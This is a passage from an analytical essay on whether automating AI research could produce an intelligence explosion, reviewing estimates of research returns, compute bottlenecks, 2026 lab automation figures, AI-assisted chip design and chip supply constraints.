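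So the model's result depends almost entirely on the hardware estimate, which comes from the history of Moore's law. That history is unusually long and well documented, but it describes a single path of improvement, mostly making transistors smaller. The next 20 doublings could be harder to achieve than the last 20. Chip progress has also required growing amounts of capital. If AI can supply more engineers but not more test equipment, the extra engineers will achieve less than an r of 5 suggests. Even if hardware's r were 1, the threshold would be only 28%, so on this model's assumptions explosive growth would still not require full automation.

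Epoch AI also points out that software and hardware have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because faster chips let researchers try more complex algorithms. If so, part of the progress attributed to researchers in the software estimates came from better chips. This makes a takeoff in software alone less likely, but it matters less for a takeoff in both fields together, since the chips would be improving too.

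### What the model leaves out

This version of the model excludes bottlenecks. It sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks done by AI and tasks done by people to 1, so adding AI labour keeps raising output however abundant that labour becomes.

Suppose AI does 13% of the tasks. With a σ of 1, each thousandfold increase in AI labour multiplies output by almost 2.5. With a σ of 0.5 and the same weight on AI, even unlimited AI labour raises output by only 15%. The gain from each new AI worker soon falls almost to zero, and the feedback loop stops. The 13% threshold is therefore how much automation would be enough if weak links didn't matter. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this in their column, calling their result a "statement about possibility". They think bottlenecks are important and add them in an extension of the model.

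The model also assumes that adding researchers always speeds up progress, however many there already are. With λ at 0.5, for example, multiplying the number of researchers by 100 always makes progress ten times as fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) thinks this is implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

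Trammell addresses this by adding a limit on how much research effort people or AIs can usefully apply at once. The limit rises with better tools, such as simulators that let engineers test many designs at the same time or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If the limit rises as fast as the AI workforce, it makes no difference. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

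We can't tell from past growth rates which of these cases applies, because a shortage of researchers has probably been the tighter limit until now. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time.

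## Whether AI software research can accelerate on its own

The feedback loop within AI software research is faster than the loops through chips or the wider economy because software can improve without new factories or customers. Whether it could cause a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware, depends on how much each improvement adds to the research workforce and on what else that workforce needs.

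### From better algorithms to more researchers

An algorithm that halves the computing power each AI researcher needs lets a company run twice as many on the same chips. Or the company can keep the same number and use the spare computing power to make each one more capable. Either way, the next improvement should come sooner, unless it is much harder to find or the researchers run short of something else.

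The AI research workforce could be very large from the start. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if AI did research as well as human experts and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These companies now employ thousands. Efficiency gains at today's pace would multiply the AI workforce by another 100 within months or years.

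Chan and his co-authors also list four frictions. Ideas get harder to find. Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and either could run short. Some tasks may resist automation. Finally, some steps take a fixed amount of time. A training run, for example, can last three months or more.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

Researchers have studied the first friction most. If AI did all the research and had everything else it needed, progress would accelerate with r above 1 and fade with r below 1. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the speed of software progress in several areas of computing with the growth in the number of researchers. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which would put r above 1.

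Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts their estimates at between 1 and 4 and lists them with later ones. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09). The lowest estimate on the list is 0.83, from the chess program Stockfish.

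How much progress speeds up depends heavily on how far r is above 1. Suppose software does its own research and λ is 1, meaning that researchers don't duplicate one another's work. If r is 1.9, the software has to become about 130 times as efficient before progress is ten times as fast. If r is 1.2, it has to become a million times as efficient, and it could reach a natural limit long before that.

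Ho and Whitfill think the debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. Counting papers in one field misses ideas that came from other fields, and counting a company's own staff misses research done elsewhere. They recommend experiments as the best way to learn more.

Even the speed of past progress is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of how much less computing power developers need each year to train a model of a given quality. The table shows the r that each estimate implies under their assumption that research effort tripled every year.

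| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, largest models | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.14 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.10 |

Under the same assumption about effort, r could be well below 1 or above 2. The evidence slightly favours a value above 1 for language models, but does not settle the question.

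### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

Even a high r would not be enough for software research to accelerate on its own if AI researchers ran short of computing power for their experiments. On fixed hardware, any added researchers would have to share the same chips.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) model research effort in the ideas equation as a combination of labour and computing power, with an elasticity of substitution σ between them. When AI can do everything human researchers do, the condition for an explosion depends on σ.

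| σ between labour and computing power | Condition for an explosion |
| --- | --- |
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r times labour's weight in research above 1 |
| Below 1 | β below zero |

If σ is exactly 1 and labour has half the weight, an explosion requires r to be above 2. If σ is below 1, it requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers alone could cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

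They estimated σ from companies' spending. When computing power gets cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company buys more of it per researcher, and the size of this response gives σ. The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, labour and computing power replace each other easily, and a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

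Whitfill and Wu also estimated a second version, which replaces raw computing power with the number of training runs near the size of the largest models that a company's research chips could carry out. Algorithms that work in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need experiments close to that size, which keeps growing. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for left and right shoes.

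The same spending can give both answers. Suppose wages stay constant, computing power becomes ten times cheaper, and the largest training runs become 100 times bigger. A company that spends ten times as much on computing power per researcher gets 100 times as much computing power per researcher. The price fell tenfold and the quantity rose 100-fold, so σ is 2. But a full-size experiment now costs ten times as much, so the company can run only as many per researcher as before. The price of an experiment rose tenfold and the quantity didn't change, so σ is zero.

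The disagreement is about what researchers need, and the data can't resolve it. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power at most companies, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of research and development computing power went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The first estimate is also doubtful, because allowing for the size of training runs changed the result completely, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right input.

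Other evidence suggests that algorithmic progress depends on scale. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports that the algorithms that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and test. Tadepalli describes a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older models with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on model size.

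That history may overstate the problem. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers expected to have many more chips each year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that suit large models. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for different algorithms. Chan and colleagues add that developers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and that AI researchers might get better at making these predictions.

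Software progress could also accelerate greatly despite a bottleneck if σ is only a little below 1. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson describes a case with a σ of about 0.83, in which unlimited AI labour makes software progress roughly 30 times as fast, so that a year's progress would take about 12 days. With equal weights on labour and computing power, a σ of 0.1 would limit the gain in speed to 8%.

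A reader of Davidson's post objected that the ratio of labour to computing power in AI research has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson agreed that this is evidence against a low σ for raw computing power, but found it less convincing for experiments close to the size of the largest models, which is the case that matters most.

### Cheaper AI labour and a wider range of tasks

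The calculations so far treat research as one kind of work, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than he does.

Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks, as Jones and Tonetti do for the economy. AI can then improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all (the automation share, f), or in efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. The tasks are complements in production, with a σ of 0.61.

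Efficiency gains alone soon reach a limit. If AI can do half the tasks and people concentrate on the rest, even unlimited AI labour raises research output to only about six times what the people could produce alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

Greater capability alone can't cause an explosion either, but for a different reason. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. Research output can't exceed that of 2,000 people however many tasks AI learns, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both kinds of improvement to be fast enough.

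Tadepalli measures each as a return, which must be above 1. The efficiency return is r for the cost of running AI. He combines four sources to estimate that AI does about 2.5 times as much work per unit of computing power each year while research staff grow 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07.

The capability return is the number of times the limit on research output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. To estimate it, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of how long a task can be, in human working time, for AI to complete it with a 50% success rate. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software. From the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of the length automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives a return of 3.45.

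Both returns are very uncertain, as 200,000 simulated draws from the plausible range of each input show.

| | Efficiency | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| Median draw | 1.07 | 2.01 |
| 95% interval | 0.45–2.52 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Share of draws above 1 | 56% | 85% |

In 49% of draws, both returns are above 1, so growth explodes. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter limit, which holds in 80% of draws. The estimates of efficiency growth from his four sources range from 9% a year to more than threefold a year. Growth explodes in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

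The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which probably makes it too optimistic. Cunningham and colleagues assume that this computing power has roughly tripled every year. If it counted for half of research effort, effort would have grown faster than Tadepalli assumes, and the efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to about 0.94. The model may also be too pessimistic in another respect, because it always leaves some tasks to humans and so doesn't cover what would happen after full automation.

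### The gain from each new model

Cunningham and colleagues compare the productivity gain from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the gain that a self-sustaining loop would need, so they don't have to specify how AI and people divide the work. In past data, making training 2.7 times as efficient has added about 6.5 points. If r is 1, research productivity must also rise 2.7-fold over those 6.5 points to keep the loop going, which gives their threshold of 15% per point.

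To estimate the actual gain, they compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly 12-fold rise.

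The true gain is probably lower, because faster engineering doesn't speed up research by the same amount if experiments still take as long. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

The threshold is no more certain, because it depends on r. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models lowers it from 15% to about 8%, just below the estimated gain, while the chess estimate of 0.83 raises it to almost 19%. Cunningham and colleagues are probably right that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, but the margin could be small.

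In their model, acceleration can also stay narrow. AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results quickly, while abilities that are harder to test keep improving at their old pace. Some of the easily tested work also has limited room for improvement. For example, if the code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches half the chip's maximum speed, research can at most double the code's speed.

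### Putting millions of AI researchers to work

None of these calculations includes Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. He gives two reasons why AI research has such a limit. First, some computations can't start until others have finished, so a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments side by side but can't finish any single experiment sooner. Second, a million AI researchers need different plans to work on, and they have to learn from one another's results.

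AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell expects this to allow one large jump in the number of researchers who can work together productively. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to train AI researchers to think more differently from one another than people do, though today's models are much more alike than people are.

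In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one, which changes how we should read the estimates of r. AI that needs fewer experiments would help in a way that extra copies don't, because it would shorten the sequence of steps.

### What the laboratories measured in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These estimates cover tasks that researchers chose to hand over. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the company warns that part of the improvement may reflect changes in what researchers delegate.

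Success rates varied widely by type of task. Some come from OpenAI's introduction to its report, and others from a Russian summary, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Completed without human help |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
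| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Suppose a researcher divides her time equally among these five tasks, and agents take over exactly the shares in the table. She still has to do 52% of the work, so she can get at most 1.9 times as much done. If agents became perfect at monitoring, the limit would rise only to 2.1. If they became as good at writing serving code as they are at monitoring, it would rise to 2.4. These figures overstate the gain because they ignore the time she spends checking the agents' work.

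The lowest rate is for serving code, the software that determines how efficiently AI runs. Agents' weakness here matters because efficiency is the most likely bottleneck in Tadepalli's model, although better serving code is only one way to improve it.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude led 26% of the company's research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude is counted as leading when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did not work fully autonomously in any area.

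IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic built the index by sorting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into 378 detailed categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, and the company weighted the categories by the staff time spent on them. The index therefore measures how much of the work is automated, as judged by the company's own model, and the rise from 1% to 26% doesn't measure how much faster research became. If AI could do only those 26% of tasks, Tadepalli's formula would limit the gain in research output to about 2.2 times, however many copies of Claude Anthropic ran.

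Anthropic's index also allows a rough check on his capability return. His main estimate implies that AI takes over about 70% of the remaining human-only work every six months. In the index, the share of work that Claude doesn't lead fell by only about 25% between February and August. Putting that rate into his formula gives a capability return of about 0.8 instead of 3.45. The two measures define automation differently, and six months of data from one company is limited evidence, but capability may provide a smaller safety margin than his estimate suggests.

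Both companies' figures mostly concern carrying out research. Choosing what to try is a separate skill, which researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests part of this skill with eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The person or model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, but the same AI coder writes and runs the code for every participant. Each attempt can use a single chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

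The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It would need about 17 hours of computing to match an expert result that took the full 40. Since December 2025, efficiency by this measure has doubled every three months among leading models, compared with every 14 months before. If the same held in real AI research, it would ease the shortage of computing power for experiments and shorten the chains of steps that Trammell describes.

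But the quality of the models' final results, compared with the experts', has kept doubling only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models are reaching an expert's result much sooner but not going much further beyond it. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems that fit on one chip and give quick feedback, so the test can't show whether models would save as much on experiments close to the size of the largest models. And because they supplied the problems, the models didn't have to decide what was worth studying.

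That decision still rests mainly with people. *rTaste* (2026) asked AI agents to propose experiments and predict the outcomes, and found them comparatively weak at judging their own proposals. It also cites a METR assessment of four leading AI companies, which found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets. Infobae reports that OpenAI's staff credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with an agent, and one credited the agent with key insights.

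As agents take over the easier work, researchers spend more of their time on tasks that are hard to automate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects these tasks to become a constraint, and computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Running the agents also leaves less computing power for other uses. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

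The company also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If a team's output were proportional to its headcount, the first answer would mean that agents raise output by about two-thirds, far less than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. The lower figure for computing power suggests that OpenAI's researchers value a given share of it more than the same share of their team's headcount.

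## From AI software to better and more plentiful chips

AI could relieve its own shortage of computing power in two ways. It could help engineers design better chips, so that the same factories turn out more computing power, or it could help companies produce more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls these the chip technology loop and the chip production loop.

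OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeño, gives an idea of how long one pass around the technology loop takes and which parts AI has shortened.

### From architecture to data centre

Engineers first choose the chip's architecture, which defines what the chip is for and how data will move through it. They then describe its circuits in a language that looks like computer code. Next they check that the circuits work as intended, which is called verification, and give every component and wire a position, which is called layout. They send the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out. When the first chips come back, engineers test them and write software for them, and then the company can start installing them.

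Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report that work on Jalapeño began in mid-2024 and reached tape-out in about 16 months, the last nine of which covered circuit description, verification and layout. According to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026), the first chips came back in May 2026, and OpenAI planned to begin installing them by the end of the year. These dates imply roughly the following durations.

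| Stage | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Hiring a team and choosing the architecture | 7 months |
| Circuit description, verification and layout | 9 months |
| Manufacture of the first chips | 6 months |
| Testing, software and preparation for installation | 7 months |

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that designing a chip used to take 18 months to two years. If his figure covers only the nine-month stage, AI and a good team at least halved the time. If it also covers choosing the architecture, it should be compared with 16 months, and the saving is much smaller. The team also avoided difficult features such as stacking chips. A revised version of Jalapeño delivers up to 25% more performance per watt than the first, so the quick design may have left a good deal to fix.

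Even on the generous reading, the loop's generation time fell much less than the design time. With an 18-month design stage, the whole sequence would have taken about 38 months instead of 29, so halving the design stage saved less than a quarter of the total.

AI helped most with describing the circuits. The engineers used a tool called XLS, which lets them write parts of a chip in something close to ordinary programming code, which AI is good at writing. AI contributed much less to layout, which still depended largely on human engineers and on OpenAI's partner Broadcom, according to Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años* (2026). Ho's team used the industry's standard software for the final checks before tape-out. In one test after the chips arrived, AI raised the speed of a piece of software from 0.3% of the chip's theoretical limit to 89% in about 40 hours.

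People still make the main decisions about chip architecture. The start-up Architect Labs has gone furthest in handing the rest of the design work to AI. Two people wrote the specification for its Redwood chip, and AI produced the design in under two weeks, according to *Silicon is starting to design silicon* in Tom's Hardware. But no factory has made the chip, so Redwood runs only on a reprogrammable chip that imitates it, and its claimed efficiency is a projection.

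AI can also invent individual parts of an architecture. Researchers at Berkeley used a system called ArchAgent to devise a rule for what a processor should keep in its fast local memory. In two days it found one that beat the best existing rule by 5.3% on Google's workloads, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*. But ideas get harder to find for AI too. ArchAgent needed 18 days to gain 0.9% on an older benchmark that researchers had already worked on heavily.

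### Gains in a circuit and gains in a chip

In November 2026, OpenAI gave more detail on what its models had contributed. Engineers build logic from small standard circuits called cells. The Jalapeño team estimated that changes the models proposed reduced the area of these cells by about 13% in the chip's vector unit and 10% in its matrix unit, both of which do arithmetic. Tests on the finished chips confirmed that the changes worked.

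OpenAI also worked on circuit blocks from AMD's flagship graphics processor. Its model improved their power use, performance and area by up to 14%, starting from designs that AMD had already optimised heavily. OpenAI describes this as roughly a year of progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design that it sent for manufacturing. On blocks for AMD's next flagship central processor, the gains were below 10%.

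Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that these percentages apply to individual blocks, not whole chips. Even a single block can improve much less than some of its parts. OpenAI reported in August that AI had improved one type of multiplier by 56% and a circuit for combining products by 21%, but the matrix unit as a whole shrank by only 10%.

If the matrix unit takes up 30% of a chip's area and the vector unit 10%, shrinking them by 10% and 13% respectively makes the whole chip 4.3% smaller. The rest of the area holds other components, which in Jalapeño include two separate networks for moving data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

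Speed has a similar limit. When a language model writes its answer, the chip often has to wait for data from memory. If it spends 60% of its time waiting, even infinitely fast arithmetic would make it only 1.7 times as fast. Arithmetic and memory are complements in production, and the measured gains from AI have so far been mainly in arithmetic.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as comparable Nvidia systems. Most of that advantage can't come from arithmetic units that are a tenth smaller. OpenAI attributes it to designing the chip, memory, network and software together solely to run language models, and people chose that design. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that Jalapeño isn't meant for training. It could therefore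 be used to run more AI researchers, but not to train their successors.

The models are getting better at this work. OpenAI asked five of them to speed up two small open-source processors, and the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest average score on both. All five did better when they designed a processor from written requirements, perhaps partly because they could leave out features that the test didn't reward. The test also allowed designs with up to 16 times the original area, a size that would be far too expensive for most products.

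### Verification becomes the slow step

Whenever Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process, it must redraw its library of 2,500 to 3,000 cells. Bill Dally, its chief scientist, says in PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised* that this one task used to take eight people about ten months. A program called NVCell now does it overnight on one graphics chip, and its cells match or beat the human designs in size, power use and delay.

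That eliminates 80 person-months of work, but the chip is finished sooner only if the other stages were waiting for the library. Dally says verification is now the slowest step on the way to tape-out, and Nvidia hopes to speed that up with AI too. Engineers have good reason to verify a chip thoroughly, because a mistake can't be fixed with an update as it can in software. It may require another manufacturing run, which took about half a year in Jalapeño's case.

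### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip, which arranges the large blocks of a chip, is the best-known case of AI in layout and the most disputed. It treats the task as a game, placing one component at a time and receiving a reward based on the quality of the finished layout. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, it produces layouts in hours that match or beat those that take people weeks or months. Google used ten AlphaChip layouts in one generation of its AI chips, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after.

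*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) disputed that AlphaChip was better than older methods. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), its developers Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied that the test was unfair because the critics hadn't first trained AlphaChip on other chips, which is its main advantage. They said the critics had also given it much less computing power, stopped its training too early and used outdated chip technology.

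Cheng and colleagues have since repeated their tests to address these objections. They started from Google's pre-trained version of AlphaChip, gave it more computing power and twice the recommended amount of further training, and added more modern designs. They compared it with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the helpful ones. Annealing produced shorter wiring in seven of nine cases and scored better on AlphaChip's objective in six. AlphaChip did better on a measure of signal timing in six. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases with larger designs. On one of these designs, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with about 900 for annealing and fewer than three for a commercial tool.

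Goldie and colleagues note that *Nature*, which published the original work, investigated the complaints and upheld the work. They also report that AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, not counting ties, in a blind test at Google in 2020, but the licences for such tools forbid publishing a comparison that names them. Like Goldie and colleagues, Kahng has a stake in the dispute, because he helped to develop one of the methods that AlphaChip was said to surpass.

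Google's repeated use of AlphaChip's layouts is good evidence that they work in real products. The tests by Cheng and colleagues are stronger evidence on whether AlphaChip beats conventional software, because other researchers can check them, whereas Google had still not released all of its code and data by November 2025. The feedback loop depends on this comparison, because software was placing circuits long before AlphaChip, and AI speeds up chip progress only by as much as it improves on that software.

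### Forethought's estimates

Forethought estimates how likely each loop is to sustain an acceleration once AI does all the work in it.

| Loop | Probability | Main delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software alone | 50% | Training new models: months |
| Chip technology alone | 65% | Adapting factories and making new chips: many months |
| Chip production alone | 80% | Building new factories: years |
| Software and chip technology | 75% | |
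| All three | 90% | |

These probabilities are judgements that Forethought calls very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation. If the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough would be about 82%. The lower figure of 75% makes sense because the same problem could weaken both, for instance if extra intelligence did little to help research.

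Forethought's estimate for chip technology starts from the historical r of about 5 for hardware research. If thinking accounts for 60% of what goes into that research, r falls to 3. Better chips can be used to train more capable AI as well as to run more copies, which might double r to 6. The easiest ideas will run out, which lowers r to perhaps 4, and it falls further as chips approach physical limits.

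The doubling is the most speculative of these steps. Without it, the same reasoning would give an r of about 2, which is still above 1 but leaves much less room for ideas to become harder to find.

The 80% for chip production rests on a simpler argument. If robots could do all the work of building and running chip factories, from mining the materials to making more robots, twice as many robots could build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots themselves would then push r above 1. Robots can't do this yet, so for now the production loop depends on AI companies and their investors paying for factories that people build.

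### Factories, machines and memory

Chipmaking does not lack money at present. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Jalapeño, expects to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that TSMC has nearly 20 chip factories and packaging plants in development. It used to build only four or five new factories at once, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Its capacity for chips made with its newest process, 2-nanometre, should more than double in 2027.

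But new factories take time to build and equip. In October 2026 TSMC announced another one in the city of Tainan, where it expects volume production to begin in the first half of 2028, at least 14 months later, as NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026) reports. TSMC has finished the building for its second factory in Arizona, but it is still installing the machines and doesn't expect high-volume production before the third quarter of 2027.

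The most important of these machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and each costs about $200 million. In April 2026 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, promised that ASML would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means". By October he had acknowledged that supply would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026).

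ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026. Jacob (2026) reports in *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* that the company aims to ship about 85 of its main model in 2027, 30% more than in 2026. It had planned to ship 110 in 2028 and may add about a dozen more. Customers wait more than a year for delivery, and the first phase of a new ASML site won't be ready until 2029. If output grows 30% a year, it doubles every 2.6 years, while by some estimates AI algorithms become three times as efficient every year.

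The supply of AI chips can grow faster than the supply of lithography machines, because ASML is upgrading machines that customers already own, TSMC is converting older production lines, and manufacturers can make AI chips instead of phone chips. But the shortage of machines will last for years, even though it meets Rosenberg's conditions for quick removal about as well as any bottleneck could. Everyone can see it, the reward for removing it is enormous, and ASML knows how to build the machines.

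Processors also need memory and packaging. Each Jalapeño chip has 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that manufacturers build in stacks. Memory makers are expanding quickly, and ASML expects its sales of memory-related equipment to rise about 75% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Even so, ASML's largest customers expect demand for their chips to exceed supply through at least 2028.

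Packaging joins the processor to its memory. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says demand for CoWoS, the company's main packaging method, still exceeds supply even though TSMC adds a great deal of capacity every year. The packages are also getting bigger. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that by 2028 TSMC plans to offer one that holds up to 20 stacks of memory. Each processor may therefore use more of the scarce memory. The finished chips still need a data centre with enough electricity.

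### Whether AI also improves manufacturing

Most of the progress behind the historical r of 5 came from making transistors smaller, which took advances in optics, materials and chemistry. The measured gains from AI so far are in circuit design, and they seem unlikely to bring returns as high.

The savings in Jalapeño are modest by the standards of that history. A circuit that is 13% smaller lets engineers fit 15% more into the same space. When density doubled every two years, the industry made that much progress in about five months, and across the whole chip rather than in one unit. Better circuits also bring a one-time gain, since engineers can shrink the same adder only until no waste is left.

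Faster design doesn't bring new manufacturing processes any sooner either. Ho doubts that OpenAI will design chips back to back at Jalapeño's pace, because the underlying technology won't be ready and a chip 2% better isn't worth installing. TSMC began volume production with its 2-nanometre process in late 2025 and plans to do so with a successor, A14, in 2028. NVCell can help companies start using such a process sooner once TSMC has developed it.

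AI could work on manufacturing directly. Forethought's chip technology loop requires this because it includes all the research at companies such as TSMC and ASML. Forethought expects AI to automate this work later than software research. Specialists pass much of the knowledge to one another and it never reaches AI companies as training data, the tasks are more varied, and the experiments need physical equipment.

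The need for equipment could limit hardware research even if AI did all the thinking. Forethought assumes that thinking accounts for 60% of the inputs to this research. If so, and if σ between thinking and the other inputs were 0.5, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that research effort could rise to at most 2.5 times its present level, however much AI labour was available. That would speed up chip progress considerably, but continued acceleration would require more test equipment or AI that learned more from each experiment.

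## From AI to mathematics, laboratory science and medicine

Mathematics needs almost no test equipment, unlike chip research. A mathematical result is a proof, and a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its language. AI can therefore find and test a result entirely on a computer.

Progress has been very fast as a result. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express article *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the results settled 90 of the top 500 open problems on one list. This doesn't establish how much they help other fields, and for one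 of the most useful calculations in science the answer is discouraging.

### What a faster Fourier transform is worth

The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies, like separating a chord into notes. MRI scanners, mobile phones and much scientific software depend on it. Calculating it directly takes about N² operations for N samples. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), published in 1965, takes about N log N, which is roughly 100 times fewer operations at 1,024 samples, according to IEEE's *Fft*.

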